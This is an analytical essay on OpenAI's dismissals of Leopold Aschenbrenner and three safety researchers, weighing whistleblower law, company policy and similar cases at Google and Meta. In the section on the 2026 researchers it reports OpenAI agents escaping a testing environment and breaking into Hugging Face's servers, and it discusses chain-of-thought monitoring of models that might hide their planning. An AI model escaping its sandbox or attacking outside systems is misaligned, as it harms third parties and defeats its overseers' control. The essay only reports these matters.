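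Other employees worried about AI had the same difficulty. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them in 2024 because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### Did the law protect sending the document to outsiders?

Section 1102.5 would not have covered Aschenbrenner's sharing of the brainstorming document with three outside researchers, even if the document had described a crime, which he does not say it did. The researchers were not a government agency, had no authority over him and could not correct anything at OpenAI.

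An at-will employer can dismiss someone over a document that is harmless or that it wrongly believes to be confidential. OpenAI therefore did not have to show that the line about AGI by 2027–2028 was secret or that the recipients could have done harm with it, which makes most of the argument about the document legally irrelevant.

OpenAI could also punish Aschenbrenner for something it tolerated in his colleagues, unless it treated him differently for an unlawful reason. If the memo was a protected report, evidence that OpenAI's researchers often shared similar drafts would still help him, because it would suggest that the company punished him over the memo.

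### The exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner an exit agreement only when he left, so it did not govern either act. These agreements affected what former employees could say about the company, and they became a scandal a month after his dismissal.

Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and the promise not to criticise the company was for life. Such a promise can restrict far more than a confidentiality agreement, because it can cover opinions based entirely on public information. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

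The open letter of June 2024 that Achiam criticised was called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, the two signatories from outside OpenAI were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* listed the four commitments the signatories wanted from AI companies:

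- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, or retaliate against employees for criticism about risks
- to create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations
- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

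The letter's signatories thought employees should be able to take their concerns to the board, as Aschenbrenner did with the memo, though they asked for an anonymous process and he had used his own name.

The brainstorming document fits their requests much less well. They wanted companies to tolerate disclosures of confidential information by employees who had already tried other ways of raising a concern, whereas Aschenbrenner was looking for feedback. If the document contained no trade secrets, it might have fallen within the "culture of open criticism" the signatories wanted, but even that request was about concerns rather than drafts in general.

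In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. They also said the agreements illegally made workers give up their federal right to whistleblower compensation. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* summarised a Washington Post report on the complaint.

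These were allegations, and they concerned reports to the government. Aschenbrenner had written to directors and outside researchers, so a ruling against the agreements would not have settled whether either act was lawful.

US senators also wrote to Altman that summer about "emerging safety concerns" at the company, as quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

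### Would OpenAI's own policy protect him now?

OpenAI has a public policy on how employees can raise concerns. The earliest known published version dates from October 2024, six months after the dismissals, so it cannot show what rules applied to Aschenbrenner. In introducing the current version, OpenAI (2026) says it launched its Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service, in April 2024. Aschenbrenner could not have used the service for the memo, which he wrote earlier.

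In the October 2024 version of its policy, OpenAI (2024) promised not to tolerate "retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith", even if the concern turned out to be unsubstantiated. Employees could take concerns to their manager, HR, the legal department or the Integrity Line. The policy did not list directors as a channel, although OpenAI passed some kinds of concern to the board's Audit Committee.

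The October 2024 policy would not have fit the security memo well. Its examples of security concerns were misuse of OpenAI's systems, leaks and misappropriation of data, which are all employee misconduct, while Aschenbrenner was complaining about the company's defences. OpenAI handled objections to "business or policy decisions" separately, referring them to the team responsible for the subject. His memo would probably have gone back to the people he thought were doing too little.

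The version dated 12 January 2026 is better for him because it has a separate category for AI safety concerns (OpenAI, 2026). This covers any good-faith concern that the company's products, models or services "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, third parties or society, even if the employee does not suspect a violation of the law. A memo warning that a foreign state could steal a powerful model and misuse it would very likely qualify, though one only about losing a commercial advantage might not.

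OpenAI defines retaliation as any adverse action against someone for exercising rights under the policy. A formal warning seems to fit. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and HR could claim that a warning about ignoring the chain of command falls under that exclusion.

The route to the board is also indirect. OpenAI encourages employees to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first. They can then go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line. Compliance may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate".

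The policy neither forbids employees from writing to a director nor clearly protects them if they do. Employees are expected to use the listed channels and to raise concerns "thoughtfully, constructively, and in a timely way". If the same dispute arose today, Aschenbrenner could cite the promise to protect anyone who raises concerns in good faith, and OpenAI could cite the listed channels and his sometimes undiplomatic manner.

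Sending out the brainstorming document without authorisation would still count as misconduct. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks", which covers recipients other than journalists. Employees are free to report concerns to an outside authority such as a regulator, the police or Congress, but a researcher at another organisation does not qualify as one.

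The public policy does not cover how an employee can get permission to share a draft, or how to tell a research idea from a company plan. Both questions were central to the leak allegation. OpenAI may answer them in its internal rules, but Aschenbrenner could not have learned from the public policy whether he could send the document.

On its web page about the policy, OpenAI defends its restrictions by distinguishing between raising a concern and revealing trade secrets. It says that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden, except where the law protects the disclosure, because its technology is important to national security. That is a reasonable position, and Aschenbrenner's memo was about protecting such secrets. But the ban on unauthorised disclosure covers more than trade secrets, and could include a document that would be of no use to a spy.

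According to an appendix to the policy, EU law can also protect OpenAI's staff in the European Union who disclose information to the media or civil society groups. This applies only in limited circumstances, such as when the company or an authority has already failed to act in time, or when there is an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". A request for comments on a draft would be unlikely to meet either condition.

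The policy compares well with what is known of other developers' policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, OpenAI linked to its public policy, while Anthropic reported having an unpublished one. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among leading AI companies. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish these policies, had given OpenAI detailed feedback on the 2024 version, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice.

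OpenAI's policy is also weaker protection than a statute, because OpenAI wrote it, investigates complaints under it and can change it. To enforce it in court, an employee would probably have to show that it was part of their contract.

### Would California's new law cover the memo?

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A law like this normally applies only to later events, so it would not help Aschenbrenner, but it could help a researcher who did the same things now. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

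The Act's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of model weights that leads to death, injury or property damage, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

Aschenbrenner worked on ways to control systems more capable than people, so someone in his job could argue that he was addressing the risk of losing control. OpenAI might answer that only managers and security staff are "responsible" for such risks, and that a researcher just studies them. Izmailov worked on reasoning, so he would have been less likely to count as a covered employee.

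A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
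- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers risks from how a developer stores a model, so he could argue that poorly protected weights would let a thief use the model to build a weapon. But he would need to explain how the theft could lead to such an incident and show that the danger was specific. A warning that China might catch up with American developers would not be enough.

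The other kind of report, that the developer has violated the Act, may matter more. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against theft by insiders or outsiders. If the developer does not follow its framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

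An employee who reported that OpenAI was not following its published security practices would therefore be reporting a violation of the law. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo probably did not report one. The Act also preserves the protection of section 1102.5 for employees who are not "covered", so a researcher outside that definition could rely on the older law. The California Legislature's *California § 1102.5* shows no amendment to that section since Senate Bill 497, but the section now protects more reports about security because there are more security duties to violate.

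However, the Act does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer can comply by describing modest measures and carrying them out. An employee who wrote a memo arguing that those measures would not stop a foreign state would not be reporting a violation, and Aschenbrenner's memo, as he describes it, sounds closer to that. The duty to describe cybersecurity practices also covers only model weights, while he was worried about algorithmic secrets too.

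A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Directors probably qualify for the same reasons as before. Outside researchers do not, so the Act would not have protected sending them the brainstorming document.

Third-party evaluators are not on the list either. This could matter for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. One of them said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company thought he was talking too much to such evaluators.

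Large developers must also have an internal process for covered employees to report these dangers and violations anonymously. The company must give an employee who files a report monthly updates. At least quarterly, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

An employee with a qualifying concern would no longer need to approach directors himself, as Aschenbrenner did. California's legislature evidently wants directors to know about such concerns, which makes it harder to justify punishing an employee for telling them.

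Developers must inform covered employees of these rights. The Act lets them either give an annual written notice or keep a notice on display at work and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary for employers, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), describes the annual notice as compulsory.

Courts apply the same contributing-factor test under the Act as under section 1102.6. An employee can also ask a judge for a temporary order against the employer while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the alleged retaliation would discourage colleagues from speaking up.

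Such an order cannot stop the developer from dismissing the employee for unrelated conduct. OpenAI would probably call sharing a document with outsiders unrelated. The employee would reply that the company would have given him only a warning if he had not reported a security problem. If he showed that his report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him even without the report.

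Congress could still override part of the Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that a proposed federal package would replace frontier safety laws in California and other states with federal rules. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the safety bill in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. It is unclear whether the package would affect California's whistleblower protections.

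### Would the federal whistleblower bill go further?

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover the security memo more clearly than any of the rules above. It would forbid AI companies to retaliate against people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

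The U.S. Senate text begins its definition of a security vulnerability with "any failure or lapse". The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the term generally covers failures that could let hackers, thieves or foreign entities obtain certain AI technology. Aschenbrenner's description of his memo is very close to this. Security vulnerabilities are a separate category from violations of federal law, so he apparently would not have needed to show that OpenAI was breaking the law.

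The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike the whistleblower rules in SB 53, it would not require a researcher to be responsible for managing risk. He would have to reasonably believe he was reporting a vulnerability or violation. According to Legisletter's plain-language summary, *S. 1792*, he could report to Congress, the Justice Department or his own boss, and if the company retaliated, he could win his job back and twice his lost pay.

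An internal memo to senior people would therefore probably qualify, although whether a report to directors does could depend on how the bill defines an employer's representatives. Sharing the brainstorming document with outside researchers would not qualify on this summary. Chuck Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents the bill mainly as a way to protect disclosures to the federal government from restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, not as a way to let researchers exchange drafts.

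The bill had not become law by early November 2026, when The Legal 500 described it as pending. In late September, Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. The Senate had originally sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman to support it.

If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may therefore depend on the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

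The table shows the most likely result for each act under each rule, assuming Aschenbrenner described both acts accurately. Each entry is an inference, not a ruling.

| Rules | Giving the security memo to board members | Sending the brainstorming document to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 in April 2024 | Probably not protected, because weak security was not clearly illegal | Not protected |
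| OpenAI's policy of January 2026 | Probably protected as a safety concern, but the direct approach to directors could cause a dispute | Misconduct, unless someone authorised it |
| SB 53 and section 1102.5 in late 2026 | Protected if the memo reported a broken security commitment; SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a specific catastrophic danger | Not protected |
| Federal bill, if enacted | Probably protected | Not protected |

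## Do similar dismissals show a pattern?

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all publicly criticised the speed or direction of AI development. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say this was a pretext. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the press first reported them.

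The resemblance to Aschenbrenner's case could mean that OpenAI uses its leak policy against critics. It could also mean only that OpenAI investigates leaks to protect valuable secrets, and that safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do.

### What the three researchers worked on

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should keep the reasoning of AI models readable. A reasoning model writes out steps, called its "chain of thought", before answering, and someone who reads them may notice that the model is planning something it shouldn't. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted.

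Developers could lose the ability by designing models that do more of their reasoning internally and write less of it down. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

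Korbak dealt with outsiders because of a security incident. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let Redwood and METR, a nonprofit third-party evaluator, examine its records of the attack and made Korbak their technical contact. METR then took on Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

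People familiar with the matter told the Journal that managers and staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property away from outside groups. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would get too little access.

Wang campaigned for slower development. The three researchers credit her with coining the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI work so that safety research can catch up. In July, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing. Wang counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of those companies' staff.

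All three posted warnings on X in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he could say so. Wang warned about rushing to build AI that improves itself.

These posts give OpenAI a possible motive for retaliation, but many people in the industry were voicing similar worries. Pachocki himself wrote publicly that he feared a race to build models nobody could monitor. Korbak's post is also evidence that, three weeks before his dismissal, a well-informed employee believed OpenAI tolerated open criticism.

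### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

OpenAI's security investigators then called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and some other employees. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear.

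A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak says the company told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He wrote on X that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that nobody told him which messages were the problem. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to suggest that he had leaked secrets. Both men say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages.

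A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that people throughout Silicon Valley treat disappearing messages as a basic security precaution.

He has a point, because deleting old messages limits what a thief can learn from a stolen phone. But the setting also removed messages that OpenAI could have checked for secrets and the researchers could have used in their defense. If the researchers had used the setting for months, it was probably a habit. Turning it on after OpenAI announced the inquiry would look much worse. Neither side seems to have said when they turned it on.

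Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing any outside OpenAI. METR has since hired Greenblatt, which suggests it trusts him, though METR may not have seen OpenAI's evidence.

In its published statements, OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling information but not of being the article's source. An employee could break the rules on contacting Greenblatt without having any contact with The Information. OpenAI may therefore have dismissed all three without finding out who leaked the details about Astra.

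### The executive's email

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason. She says the company told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

By her account, OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox so she could do recruiting work. She asked IT to remove the access nearly a year before her dismissal, but IT did not act, and she could not remove it herself. Her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive immediately, asked IT again to remove her access and did not share the contents.

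Financial Express quoted her as saying "none of this was hidden". OpenAI should be able to check her story easily, since requests to an IT department usually leave a record. The company has not publicly disputed that she made those requests.

The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given. OpenAI may have objected to how often she opened the executive's messages or to what she did with them, but it has not said. Her case should therefore be considered separately from the other two. She was also in contact with people outside the company, but the only specific allegation she has described did not involve METR or Greenblatt.

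### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The researchers responded with a letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees, which they later posted on X. They denied being the source of the article about Astra and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* lists their recommendations:

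- OpenAI should keep its promise to bring in third-party evaluators, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon it.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
- It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They believed staff could no longer tell what the company allowed.

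On the accusations, they wrote that OpenAI was making up its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. Korbak believed he was following company policies and norms when he used informal contact to build trust with the evaluators. Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and they wrote that he had acted "within the company's norms as they stood at the time".

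That wording is narrower than a claim that he followed every written rule. Aschenbrenner's defence has the same weakness because it also relies on what colleagues normally did.

OpenAI responded on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 7 October an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. On 9 October, after the researchers had gone public, OpenAI posted a longer statement saying its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".

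The company added that it usually keeps employment matters private and that arguing in public would not help. It promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. It told NPR, in the report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* later quoted the company describing a "pattern of misconduct".

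If OpenAI is right about a wider breach, the researchers could be correct on every point in their letter and still have deserved dismissal. But nobody outside the company can check that claim, and the researchers say they do not know what it refers to. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them with its specific concerns and predicted that it would not. The company's wish for privacy is a good reason not to publish its evidence, but a poor reason to withhold it from the people it fired. Its lawyers may have been more worried about a lawsuit than about privacy.

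### How strong is each side's case?

OpenAI had a real leak to investigate, and it had good reason to keep the leaked information secret. Other developers protect the same kind of information. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October 2026, it told its employees not to share model architectures with them because it thought the risk of a leak was too high. OpenAI's security team may also have been unusually nervous. The Free Press Journal reported that police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

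The timing also slightly supports OpenAI's account. Altman had promised on 12 September to give third-party evaluators more access, and OpenAI had just signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House, so firing three well-known safety researchers then was certain to attract criticism. A company that only wanted to get rid of some critics could have waited, although managers can misjudge how people will react.

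The researchers' best argument is that OpenAI had approved much of the contact it later seemed to hold against them. OpenAI chose Korbak to work with METR, and METR chose Greenblatt. If Balesni is right, OpenAI had also authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. But permission to speak to someone does not cover every subject or messaging app, so OpenAI could still have found a violation.

Dismissal is a harsh penalty if the researchers' only violation was using Signal. It would be much easier to defend if they had described Astra's design to someone outside the company, but OpenAI has published no evidence that they did.

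The researchers have not been equally certain about the motive. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term business interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). After the Journal's article appeared, he wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That is a realistic possibility, because investigators under pressure to find a leaker could have treated secretive messages as proof of guilt without anyone deciding to punish a critic.

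### What has happened since?

Critics of OpenAI immediately suspected retaliation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), published the day the news broke, quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of calling for a slowdown while allegedly "firing the very people hired to keep us safe". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, called the dismissals an effort to undermine AI companies' commitments on evaluators. According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while current OpenAI staff did not comment.

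These reactions are little help in establishing what happened, because the people who commented had not seen OpenAI's evidence. The silence of current staff is no more helpful, since they may have been frightened, thought the dismissals were fair, or been told not to comment.

Balesni and Korbak repeated their accusations in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026), a radio report broadcast on 23 October. At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. They also wanted him to keep the company's pause on its models until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

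The researchers' most testable fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut out third-party evaluators. OpenAI did not shut them out completely. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is due to have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

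In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise, which thezvi took to mean the same access as an employee. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Under its terms, Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Wang had warned that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". To establish something independently, Apollo may need an employee to be frank enough to point it towards evidence, but someone who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with evaluators may decide not to. Clear rules on such contact would reduce this fear, but OpenAI does not seem to have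 published any.

### How close is the parallel with 2024?

The table compares the 2026 dismissals with Aschenbrenner's. Most entries about what OpenAI told the researchers and how it searched come from the people it dismissed.

| Point | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with outside researchers | Sent the brainstorming document to three of them for comments | Korbak and Balesni dealt with METR or Greenblatt, at least partly with OpenAI's approval; the specific allegation Wang describes did not involve outsiders |
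| Leak already under investigation | None known publicly | Details of Astra's design in The Information |
| Means of communication | Google Doc shared from his work account | OpenAI's Slack, and Signal, which OpenAI had not approved; some chats had disappearing messages |
| Stated reason | Leaking, with some lesser grounds | Repeated mishandling of sensitive information |
| Explanation to the employee | The document and the disputed line; unclear whether in writing | Brief spoken reasons, nothing in writing |
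| Scope of search | His "digital artifacts" from his time at OpenAI | Personal phones, including Signal chats |
| Earlier criticism | Mainly internal, including the security memo to the board | Internal and public |
| Earlier warning | The HR warning | None reported |
| Public response | No known comment for about two months, then a few sentences | A statement on the first day and a longer one about a week later |

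The strongest similarity is that the disputed contacts were with other researchers. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all say they were doing normal safety work, and Aschenbrenner and Balesni say they removed sensitive details from what they shared, but OpenAI decided in each case that the employee had gone too far. This is reasonable evidence that the company and its safety researchers have disagreed for years about how much the researchers may discuss with colleagues elsewhere. It does not show that OpenAI punished anyone for criticism, because the same disagreement could arise with a researcher who had never complained.

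OpenAI had better grounds for suspicion in 2026 than in 2024. It was looking for the source of a known leak, and some of the people it questioned had used an unapproved app that deleted their messages. Aschenbrenner had shared his document in a way that left an obvious record. But Aschenbrenner chose his own readers, while OpenAI had put Korbak in contact with METR.

The evidence of a link between criticism and punishment is also weaker in the 2026 cases. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning if HR had not already given him one over the security memo. Nobody has reported that OpenAI told Korbak, Balesni or Wang anything similar. The closest remark is one Balesni recalls, that he spoke to safety organisations too much, which could be an objection to safety work or to the risk of a leak. Balesni also discussed his proposal with a board member, and there is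 no report that OpenAI reprimanded him for it.

The 2026 search was more intrusive. Employees usually expect that their employer can read files on its systems, but a personal phone also holds private conversations unrelated to work. It is unclear whether the three could have refused to unlock their phones without losing their jobs.

OpenAI commented much sooner and at greater length in 2026, but it was hardly more specific. Both times, it thanked the dismissed employees for speaking up and denied dismissing them for it. In 2026 it went further and said it had never dismissed any employee for raising concerns, which would include Aschenbrenner.

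Izmailov cannot be added to the comparison, because the public does not know what he allegedly leaked or to whom.

### Dismissals at Google and Meta

Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021 after she, too, had criticized her employer and allegedly breached security. Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, who left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said Gebru had resigned, while she said the company had fired her. Mitchell publicly took Gebru's side.

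In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell's work account. It told Axios that its systems had detected an account moving thousands of files and sharing them with several external accounts. A source told Axios that Mitchell had been using automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google fired her in February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data.

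If the source was right, Mitchell was collecting the files to support a complaint, so her alleged breach was part of her criticism. Punishment for the breach is therefore harder to separate from punishment for the complaint than in Aschenbrenner's case, where the brainstorming document and the security memo were separate. Google was also more specific than OpenAI has been. It described the type of material and how it left the company, which at least gave Mitchell and her supporters something to dispute.

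Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that LaMDA, the company's conversational AI system, was sentient. Google put him on paid leave in June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality rules. He then told his story to The Washington Post and published a transcript of conversations with the system. Google fired him in July, citing persistent violations of its employment and data security policies. It also said it had reviewed his claims and found them baseless.

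Lemoine disclosed information openly and under his own name, so nobody had to investigate whether he had done it. Google may still have been glad to see him go, but it would probably also have dismissed an engineer who had some other reason for publishing internal transcripts. His case shows that a critic can commit a clear breach, so criticism before a dismissal doesn't prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

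In February 2025, Meta spokesperson Dave Arnold told The Verge that the company had dismissed about 20 people for sharing confidential information outside it and expected to dismiss more. Leaks from internal meetings had been reaching the press for weeks. The reports did not mention safety criticism. Meta did not name the employees, and few people outside the company discussed whether the punishment was fair.

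Some of them may have leaked because they objected to Meta's policies. But Meta dismissed several times as many people in one inquiry as OpenAI is known to have dismissed for mishandling information in 2024 and 2026 combined. Evidently, a large technology company can punish leaks harshly even when there is no dispute over AI safety.

### What can a handful of publicised cases prove?

These cases drew public attention partly because of who was involved. A safety researcher fired after criticising his employer is news, and he may have a podcast appearance or thousands of followers to help him tell his side. An engineer fired for sending a slide to a friend will probably find another job and never mention the dismissal. Employees who criticise the company and keep their jobs attract even less attention.

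A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, including 100 outspoken critics. In one year, 10% of the critics and 10% of the other employees share something they shouldn't, and the company dismisses one in five of the offenders, regardless of their opinions. It dismisses 2 critics and 18 others. If journalists report both of the critics' dismissals but only 2 of the others, the public sees four dismissals for leaking, half of them of critics, even though critics were only a tenth of those dismissed.

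Critics may also break the rules more often. Safety researchers need comments from outsiders, and those who distrust their own company may be more eager to consult people elsewhere. If 30% of the critics in the example shared something improperly, the company would dismiss 6 of them under the same policy. Critics would then make up a quarter of its dismissals for leaking, even with no bias in how it punished them. Staff might still think it a bad rule because it affects safety researchers so heavily.

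Retaliation can also stay out of public view. A critic may sign an exit agreement that stops him from discussing his dismissal, or resign before the company can fire him. Wang wrote that she and her colleagues "were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She may know of cases that have never become public. Counting the known cases could therefore make retaliation seem either more or less common than it is.

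The known cases show that AI developers will dismiss prominent safety researchers over their handling of information, even when bad publicity is likely, and that OpenAI has been unwilling to explain such dismissals in any detail. But they do not show how often critics lose their jobs, or whether a colleague with different opinions would have been dismissed for doing the same thing.

Some commentators find the repetition itself convincing. Girish Sastry, the former OpenAI employee who complained about vague explanations in 2026, adapted an old saying: "Once is happenstance, twice is coincidence, a zillion times is… OpenAI." Repetition would be good evidence if each case were persuasive on its own, but thezvi cited Aschenbrenner's story as a reason to doubt OpenAI about the 2026 dismissals. Anyone who accepts that argument and then treats the 2026 dismissals as confirming Aschenbrenner's story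 counts the same suspicion twice.

A better test would compare employees who did similar things at the same company. OpenAI's 2026 inquiry may have produced the evidence for this, because investigators questioned people besides the three the company is known to have dismissed. If some of those people had also used Signal to talk to outside researchers and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to show what else the dismissed researchers had done. If nobody else had used Signal that way, or if the company also quietly dismissed people who had never criticised it, the suspicion of retaliation would be much weaker.

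## How can a leak policy end up punishing a critic?

A critic can lose his job under a leak policy even if nobody at the company wants to punish criticism. Enforcing a confidentiality rule involves several decisions, most of which depend on judgement. If an employee's reputation as a critic makes each decision slightly harsher, he may be dismissed for something a quieter colleague would have got away with. Everyone involved could then sincerely deny retaliating against him.

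### The rule and everyday practice

Employers write confidentiality rules broadly because they can't predict which details will help a competitor. A date that looks harmless may help someone who knows how many chips the company has ordered. When Aschenbrenner asked what was confidential in his brainstorming document, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. A broad rule is riskier for critics than for most of their colleagues, because a convincing criticism usually needs facts about the company, such as the specific weaknesses in its security.

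Everyday practice is usually looser, because research would become very slow if a lawyer had to approve every draft and conversation. Aschenbrenner told Patel that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was "totally normal" at OpenAI. But informal permission depends on good relations. An employee who gets on well with his manager can casually ask whether a draft is fine to send, and will probably hear if standards change. One who has fallen out with the leadership may not hear about the change, and in a dispute he may struggle to find a colleague willing to confirm what everyone used to do.

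### The decision to search someone

Investigators need some reason to look at one employee rather than another. If hundreds of people knew a secret that reached the press, it is sensible to ask who had a motive to leak it, and anger at the employer is a possible motive. Colleagues guessing who leaked it will probably think first of the person who complains most.

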